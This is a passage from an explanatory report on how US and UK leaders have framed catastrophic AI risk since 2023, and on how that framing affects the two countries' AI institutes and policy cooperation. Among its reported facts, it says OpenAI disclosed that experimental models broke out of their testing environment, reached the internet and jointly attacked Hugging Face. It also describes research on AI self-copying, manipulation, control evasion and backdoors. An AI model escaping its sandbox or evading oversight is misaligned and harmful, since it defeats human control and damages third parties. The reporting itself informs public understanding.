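# How US and UK Leaders Talk About Catastrophic AI Risk, and What It Does to Their Cooperation

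## What is being disagreed about, and which bodies do the two countries cooperate through?

On 22 September 2026, US president Donald Trump and Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July, addressed the United Nations General Assembly within hours of each other. Trump rejected any global scheme to control artificial intelligence (AI), while Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards", as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham also announced in his speech that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States, as Stan noted in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

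It is unclear whether governments cooperate less in testing AI models, sharing security information and signing international agreements when their leaders describe the technology's dangers so differently, or whether officials carry on much as before. The events of that day fit either possibility. *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham* (Lawless, 2026) describes a first meeting between the two leaders that overran its scheduled thirty minutes, with Trump declaring transatlantic relations "more up" than under Burnham's predecessor. One cordial meeting is weak evidence, though, because any damage from a public disagreement might take months to appear, and might appear somewhere less public.

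### The terms

The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If terrorists used a model to design a virus that killed fifty million people, the harm would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent could count as existential even if it killed very few people.

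Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could lead to harm of any size. Britain's AI Security Institute studies whether systems have some of the abilities involved: doing their own AI research, copying themselves, manipulating humans and otherwise evading attempts to control them. Journalists use the phrase more loosely, for almost any case of a system doing something its makers did not intend.

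Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. People worry about it mainly because each generation of models could build the next one faster, leaving humans less and less time to check the results. Burnham told a committee of British lawmakers on 30 November that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also said the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

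Framing, a term that isn't specific to AI, means choosing which features of an issue to stress when talking about it. The usual reference is a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, by Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication. Entman gave frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news about foreign civil wars. In that frame, the war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their aggression was the moral wrong, and US support for the other side was the remedy. Entman wrote that a single sentence can perform more than one of these functions, though many perform none.

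Trump's key sentence at the UN does all four. He said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI. The problem is foreign control over the technology, much more than the technology itself, and the cause is whoever is constructing the scheme. The words "globalist" and "scheme" express the moral judgment, and the remedy is to reject the scheme.

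Burnham's sentence was milder: "Fundamental decisions on this technology are too important to be left to chance." The problem, as he framed it, is that nobody accountable is making the decisions. He attributed this to drift and did not accuse anyone, not even the AI companies. The words "too important" express his judgment. In his next sentence he gave the remedy, saying that elected governments must make these decisions.

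Neither man, in those two sentences, made any claim about how dangerous AI is. Both were talking about who should decide. Trump objected to foreigners deciding and Burnham objected to nobody deciding, and two people could hold those positions while agreeing on every fact about the risk. (Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone who heard it. Sorting the sentences this way says nothing yet about their effects.)

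### Extinction, security and rules

Public debate tends to conflate three logically separate claims: that AI could cause human extinction, that AI is a security danger now, and that the world needs international rules for it.

The Trump administration accepts the security claim but rejects the call for rules. Trump has dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax", as Hits Radio recalled in its report on the UN speeches. Yet in August 2026 his officials finished designing voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The administration would have little reason to design such tests if it saw no danger in AI. It is harder to judge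 how substantial the tests are, because the White House had still not published the testing framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Burnham accepts the security claim too. He told the same November committee that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays out welfare and pensions. He also wants the rules. His position on extinction is more careful than the headlines suggest. He said that people must heed the warnings from industry insiders, but someone can do that without expecting extinction, if they think the chance is too large to ignore.

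Other combinations are also coherent. Someone could think extinction is a real possibility and still oppose a treaty because they expect rivals to cheat, so that only honest countries would slow down. Someone else could find the extinction talk absurd and still want international rules to stop criminals from seeking out the model with the weakest safeguards. So if a leader dismisses one of these claims, that is only weak evidence of where the leader stands on the other two.

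The call for rules is directed at the G20, a group of nineteen large economies plus the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders meet once a year and issue declarations that are not legally binding. The United States chairs the group in 2026 and Britain in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, at a summit in November 2027.

The evidence from September suggests that the two governments plan to cooperate where they both see a danger. The defence partnership is supposed to protect critical national infrastructure, a present security concern, and does not require either government to take a view on extinction or accept a global rulebook. But Burnham gave no details of the partnership in the speech, so it may seem to fit this pattern partly because there is so little to examine.

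### The two institutes

The US and UK governments do most of their technical work on frontier AI risk through two small public bodies. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023. It describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its staff test leading models before and after release, research how to make them safer, and brief ministers and allied governments on what they find. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its research covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and the risk of losing control of systems that do not behave as their makers intended.

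AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator. Its pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, depends on developers agreeing to give it access. British officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility of new models, and have threatened legislation if they do not get it. As of September 2026, they had not carried out the threat.

Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham's government abolished. MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) that AI policy and dealings with the institute were moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister's work. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its official page.

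The American counterpart has a smaller budget and a new name. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms this. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, which can mislead because researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human. The "commercial SI systems" in the center's official description are the AI products that companies sell. The center was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. That abbreviation is still handier and may return, because a bill before Congress would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

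CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It has no more power than AISI to compel developers to give it access. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list does not include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for other risks. CAISI also evaluates foreign systems and has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

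CAISI's duties include representing US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In slides prepared in March, NIST (2026) set a similar aim, to shape the international environment in favour of American AI. CAISI, AISI's natural partner in Washington, therefore has orders to resist foreign regulation that the administration considers excessive, which could easily include Burnham's global standards. Scientists at the two bodies can still compare test results, but a British official who wants to move from shared tests to shared rules will be talking to people whose instructions may require them to resist.

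The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Official figures roughly agree. AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, which makes CAISI's budget between an eighth and a ninth of AISI's. However, the explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* provides only "up to" $10 million, within a total of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. AISI's budget is roughly one and a half times that larger total, but the $55 million pays for AI research and measurement in general, not just tests of frontier models.

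Members of Congress from both parties think the center needs more support. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the bill that would rename CAISI, give it a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

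CAISI has had trouble with its leadership as well as its money. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will now soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more funding. AISI also moved closer to the prime minister in the same year, but it did so through a public reorganisation, while the evidence for the American change comes from two anonymous sources.

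### Why Britain depends on American companies

AISI can test a model before release only if the company that built it grants access, and almost all the companies that matter are American. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) observe in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the world's advanced AI development, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will be able to use the results. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, so AISI can study those without permission, but the leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers.

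Britain could in principle build its own frontier model, but the obstacles are physical as much as financial. Cavanaugh and Singer report that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that some data center projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection.

For now Britain's access is unusually good. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic gave AISI, and no other body outside the United States, early access to its Mythos models so that testers could look for vulnerabilities before the models reached critical infrastructure. The companies also benefit, because AISI's staff find flaws that the developers want to know about. Cavanaugh and Singer think Britain could bargain harder with what it has, including its chip designers and its specialists in AI for science. That may be right over a decade, but it is not much help if a company decides next month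 to withhold a model.

Testing now depends on companies' goodwill, but a House of Commons committee has been considering a law that would require them to submit their models. A company that disliked the law could release its models late in Britain, or not at all, and CAISI's instructions on foreign regulation suggest that the US government would side with the company.

Burnham was criticised at home in September for staying out of a separate proposal for global AI rules, led by Norway and Finland, that more than twenty countries support. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States partly because Britain has "special access to American AI models" through AISI. Jones did not think this access was a good enough reason to stay out. He urged the government to sign, and to offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how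 the proposal would apply.

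## How did the two governments' language change between 2023 and mid-2026?

In late 2023 Britain was resisting new AI rules while the United States was introducing them. Both governments warned of catastrophe, though they emphasized different harms. By mid-2025 both preferred to talk about growth and national security, and in some ways they sounded more alike than they had in 2023. The gap between them widened later, after British ministers had gone back to talking about catastrophe, and was visible at the United Nations in September 2026.

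### 2023: two speeches, six days apart

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister when Britain first made AI risk a theme of its diplomacy. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak told an audience at the Royal Society that he wanted to deal with AI's dangers first, though a speech about its opportunities would have been easier. That day his government had taken what he called the "highly unusual step" of publishing its own analysis of the dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He said AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and help criminals with cyberattacks and fraud. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

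He immediately qualified this, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over it, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

He still argued for acting, because extinction would be so serious that even an unlikely and uncertain risk of it deserved attention, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. That is a reasonable argument for doing something, but it doesn't settle how much to do, because the same reasoning could support a modest research budget or a ban on the most powerful models.

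Sunak proposed relatively modest measures. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He pointed to the £100 million his government had put into a taskforce on AI safety. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, so that AI companies would no longer be "marking their own homework", and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments.

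The reassurance did not convince everyone. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, published in the conservative magazine the Spectator, Heale (2023) wrote that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname for the prime minister at certain points in the speech. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported the line about not losing sleep, but also quoted experts who thought the government still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on the harm AI was already doing.

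Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made a similar point at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined Sunak's AI summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said that these threats demanded global action.

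She then asked whether other harms were also existential. If an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

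Harris deliberately stretched the word "existential". A wrongful imprisonment is terrible for the family, but it is not an existential risk in the technical sense. She did so because officials who think only about humanity as a whole can overlook the people AI is hurting now. But when the same word covers both a cancelled healthcare plan and the end of humanity, it no longer helps anyone decide which problem to work on first.

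The two leaders also differed, less noticeably, about the most extreme risks. Sunak had linked extinction to losing control of AI. When Harris explained what people meant by the "existential threats of AI", she named only cyberattacks and biological weapons, both cases of humans misusing the technology.

Harris had the tougher policy. That week, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring AI developers to give the government their safety test results. Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and asked Congress for legislation, arguing that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of the public's wellbeing. The leader who used more frightening language wanted lighter rules.

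The two governments also showed some rivalry. Sunak wanted Britain to have a major international role in AI regulation, and Harris planned to stress that the United States would keep its global leadership, The Independent reported before she spoke.

The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, still produced an agreement. On the first day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Alice Chambers reported for Technology Record. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also gave the developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for preventing misuse and "issues of control".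 This wording covered both Harris's concern about weapons and Sunak's about runaway systems. The declaration did not mention extinction or place a binding duty on anyone.

On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Harris had announced an American AI Safety Institute in her embassy speech. The White House said it would work alongside the British institute, and the two institutes signed an agreement to do so in 2024.

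The two governments therefore cooperated closely even though they described the danger differently. This is only weak evidence that such differences don't matter, because Harris was adding to Sunak's list of dangers and neither leader dismissed the other's concerns.

### 2025: opportunity and security

By the time the countries at Bletchley met again in Paris in February 2025, as they had arranged, voters had replaced both governments. Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the British election in July 2024. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on his first day.

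The new US vice president, JD Vance, said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He thought leaders at such events were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", he said. Countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

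Vance had two main objections to safety rules. He thought excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he distrusted the people asking for it. He said that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, leaders should ask whether it would benefit the public or only the incumbent. This is an old worry in economics. A large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff and a start-up often can't, so a rule that burdens both may still help the large company.

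Sunak had responded to much the same behaviour by treating the biggest developers' warnings as a reason to take the risk seriously, whereas Vance treated their requests for regulation as a reason for suspicion. Both could be partly right, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules about it. But self-interest does not explain warnings from academics with nothing to sell. The incumbents were also not all asking for rules. During the same summit Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

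Vance objected to the proposed remedy for AI risk and to the mood of the people proposing it, but he never claimed that an AI catastrophe was impossible, or even unlikely. He promised to keep adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", which implies that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also acknowledged that his approach did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quoted in the approving opinion piece *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

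Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing statement, and three days after Vance's speech the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

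This narrowed the institute's remit. Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle set aside the social harms that Harris had urged Sunak to address and kept the more extreme risks that Sunak had stressed. He also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a topic, unless the staff had never done much on it. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, suggested they hadn't when he said that its focus had been on security from the start.

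Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other projects in his department would deal with bias and discrimination. He also reported a clear upward trend, over eighteen months, in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, he told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious people using them. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". The government was still considering loss of control, although the press release had left it out.

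The timing suggests Kyle may have been accommodating Washington. His remark about freedom of speech also seems to answer Vance's complaint in Paris that governments were using technology rules to police opinions. Still, ministers probably did not devise the whole change in three days, because the same announcement included a joint team with the interior ministry and a finished agreement with Anthropic. They may have anticipated the American mood, but that is harder to prove or rule out.

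In March 2025 Feryal Clark, the junior minister responsible for AI, told UKTN that the Conservatives had "spent far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and had drawn attention away from the ways AI was already helping the country (*UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering*). She did credit them with founding the institute.

Clark's criticism is only partly fair to Sunak. She complained about newspaper front pages, which he did not write, and he had spent much of his speech on medicine, productivity and investment. But he had chosen to quote a sentence containing the word "extinction" and could have guessed that editors would pick it. Her complaint also seems to conflict with Kyle's letter, which the same department had sent a few weeks earlier. The two are consistent if Labour objected to the publicity and not the research, which seems the most likely explanation,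 because the government kept the institute and extended its work on crime.

Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name in June, for quite different reasons from Kyle, who had changed the British name to stress how serious the dangers were. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer have to put up with it.

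Even so, the renamed center kept the tests, and Lutnick also told it to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties.

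The first reading fits the center's new diplomatic duties, which included securing "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", and the second fits the testing programme.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, has the same mixture. Most of it was about speeding AI up through fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers, and more exports of American technology. It also called for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Yet the plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it gave CAISI a leading part in testing for these.

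The plan also conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommended research into understanding and controlling such systems. Someone worried about loss of control would welcome that research, but the plan justified it as a way to make AI reliable enough for the armed forces and other users whose lives might depend on it.

By that summer, both governments had set aside much of what Harris had added in 2023 and were concentrating on cyberattacks and weapons. They still disagreed about foreign regulation, but Clark and Vance had made similar complaints about fearful talk.

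### 2026: from hard power to Hiroshima

British ministers returned to catastrophe language only gradually. On 28 April 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, spoke about AI at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) placed AI in a line of technologies that had changed warfare, from steam power to nuclear submarines. According to RUSI's report, she called it "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said that the countries which harnessed it would build far more powerful militaries. Failing to invest in British AI, she said, would be a "betrayal of British talent and British interests". The danger she stressed in these passages was falling behind, which is closer to the American idea of a race than to anything in Sunak's warning.

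Ten weeks later Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, compared AI to the atomic bomb. By then Anthropic had initially limited the release of its Mythos model, for fear that people would use it to find weaknesses in software. At the start of July the United Nations' AI panel had also warned that the gap between improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", according to Bernama's *Uk's Cooper*.

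Cooper made the comparison on 6 July in *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), an essay for Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank. The essay begins with war in Europe, a closed shipping strait, smuggling gangs and cyberattacks that had forced British firms to shut down, and it presents technological change as one part of "a perfect storm". AI was not its main subject, but the passage on AI made the news. Cooper wrote that AI might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", a phrase quoted in The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). She argued that governments had reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown them what the technology could do, and that they must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima".

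Her remedy was an international consensus on safety and guardrails that included both the United States and China. She thought Britain was well placed to build that consensus because it had hosted the Bletchley summit. A Labour minister was now treating Sunak's summit as a national asset, sixteen months after another had complained about his government's doomsday talk.

Cooper's claim, taken literally, is more modest than Sunak's. She said that rules usually come after a disaster and that this time they should come first. She did not predict an AI version of Hiroshima, which was itself a catastrophe that humanity survived. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* overstated her claim by describing it as a warning of a "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity".

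The comparison also has weaknesses. Governments did not found the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957 or open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968, when five countries had already tested nuclear weapons. If governments took 23 years after the destruction of two cities to produce that treaty, a warning about a disaster that has not happened may not achieve much quickly. The bombing of Hiroshima was also a deliberate act by a government in full control of its weapon. Some of the AI disasters that worry researchers are accidents or crimes by small groups, which a treaty that restrains governments would not by itself prevent.

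Cooper seems to have known how hard the American part would be. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* (2026) reports that her essay argued Britain should expect less from Washington, which she saw withdrawing from its old role as a global referee. The article also linked her timing to Labour politics. Labour politicians were positioning themselves for a likely Burnham government, there were reports that David Miliband would get her job, and a sweeping statement on foreign policy is partly a sign of ambition. Cooper has since left the post. Her motives make the essay weaker evidence that the whole government had changed its mind, though they don't affect whether she was right.

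Others in Westminster appeared to be moving the same way. At the end of July, ten days into Burnham's premiership, Ahmed (2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly thought AI should be formally recognized as a national and global security threat.

In those months, US security agencies sounded as urgent as any British minister. Bernama also reported that by early July the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI-powered cyberattacks could be only months away. The joint warning is weak evidence of the president's own views, and it concerned an imminent danger, the kind that Vance and Lutnick had always accepted. NIST's slides from March kept to the aims that Lutnick had set for the center abroad. When Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, the two countries' intelligence agencies agreed about the near-term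 threat, but their politicians still disagreed about international rules, as they had since Paris. By then, however, a British foreign secretary had tied those rules to the prospect of a catastrophe.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim about the risk | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Royal Society, London | Extinction is possible but unlikely, and no reason to lose sleep | Testing through a new institute and no rush to regulate |
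| 1 November 2023 | Kamala Harris, US embassy, London | AI could endanger humanity, and present harms can also feel existential | Compulsory reporting of safety tests, a US institute and new legislation |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley Park | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Voluntary openness by developers and further summits |
| 11 February 2025 | JD Vance, AI Action Summit, Paris | Overregulation threatens a new industrial revolution, and adversaries may misuse AI | Light regulation and protection of American technology |
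| 14 February 2025 | Peter Kyle, Munich Security Conference | AI could help people to build weapons, hack and commit crimes | New name for the British institute and a criminal misuse team |
| 24 February 2025 | Peter Kyle, letter to a Commons committee | Risks may also come from the models themselves | Institute to test models from any source, open or closed |
| March 2025 | Feryal Clark, interview with UKTN | The Conservatives talked too much about doomsday | More attention to AI's practical uses |
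| 3 June 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Department statement | National security has served as a pretext for censorship and regulation | New name for the US institute, voluntary tests and resistance to foreign rules |
| 23 July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | Powerful models may soon create new national security risks | Faster development, with government testing and research on control |
| 28 April 2026 | Liz Kendall, Royal United Services Institute, London | Countries that harness AI will have stronger economies and militaries | More investment in British AI |
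| By early July 2026 | Five Eyes intelligence alliance, joint warning | AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away | None reported |
| 6 July 2026 | Yvette Cooper, essay for Chatham House | AI may become the decade's greatest security challenge | International agreement on guardrails before a disaster |

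## What do American leaders say now, and why?

In Paris in 2025, Vance objected to safety rules without denying that AI could be dangerous. Trump went further in September 2026 and called the danger a hoax. By then the loudest warnings came from inside the American companies that build the most capable models.

### The warnings from the labs

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, after about four months working on the stage of training in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He had previously worked at OpenAI. According to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026), he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

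Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, because there are none. Axios explained that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people heard it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. They had a point, since being very unsure whether a plane will crash is also a good reason not to board it.

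Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, also warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. OpenAI had just announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

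People in the field had heard most of this before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, had already estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and in July about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views. The warnings were also easier to believe because OpenAI had reported some weeks earlier that experimental models had broken out of their testing environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models.

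On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He also called for international cooperation and for outside evaluators to work in the labs, where they would report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would take these steps even if nobody else did, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that they shared his concerns.

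### What Trump said

As Trump was leaving Dallas on Thursday 10 September, reporters asked if he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI. He put its lead over China at about a year, which he said was "considered a lot".

He was still fairly relaxed on Sunday 13 September, when he spoke to reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", and he complained that unnamed "negative forces" were raising fears they shouldn't raise. But he also said, "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that". These remarks suggest that he found safety rules a bit tiresome but didn't think they were a plot.

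By Monday, Trump was writing that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and he grouped it with the investigation into his links with Russia, his impeachments and warnings about climate change. In six posts on Truth Social, his social network, he named himself "the Hoax Buster" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he also called the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

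Another of the posts said that the only "control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one "in spades". That evidently isn't an argument that AI is harmless, because a harmless technology would not need such a president. Read charitably, it means an elected leader can deal with problems as they come up, without standing rules. Burnham also wants elected leaders to decide. But a safeguard that consists of one man's judgement lasts only as long as he is in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

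That same Monday Trump phoned the All In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, during an on-stage interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Trump told thousands of executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". He repeated this assurance on 21 September, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

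In his UN speech the next day, he rejected a "globalist scheme of control". In a passage that Hits Radio quoted, he said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," and promised to "watch it closely through the Department of Justice". He added that America would go on leading "safely and responsibly". The speech was milder than the posts, and in it he accepted that AI needs watching.

Trump does not seem to have changed his mind since. When Burnham gave his warning to lawmakers on 30 November, the Associated Press report on ABC News still used the September post about guardrails to represent the president's view. One reporter's use of an eleven-week-old quotation is weak evidence, but by then the American testing center had also taken its new name from "super intelligence", the term Trump announced at the UN.

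### Why he says it

Basu thinks the optimistic story about AI suits Trump almost perfectly. It has a race America is winning, new data centers and power plants, a booming stock market, technology bosses competing for his attention and, lately, a class of experts telling him no. In Basu's account, Trump always favoured rapid development, but he came to see the boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to take away his place in history.

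Timing also mattered, because the alarm had sent share prices down and opposition to data centers had become a major issue in November's congressional elections. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Doescher (2026) likewise complained in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that Democrats had uniformly followed the lead of the heads of the AI labs.

None of this means that he is wrong. He and the people around him have also given reasons, and put together these make a better argument than the posts do:

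AI will largely decide which country is the most powerful. America is only about a year ahead of China, so a serious slowdown could lose it that lead. New rules would slow only America, because they bind only those who obey them. The companies calling for rules have money at stake, so nobody should take their warnings at face value. Even without new rules, the public has some protection, because courts and prosecutors can already act against a company whose products cause harm.

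Someone could accept all of that without thinking AI is safe.

### How short is the lead?

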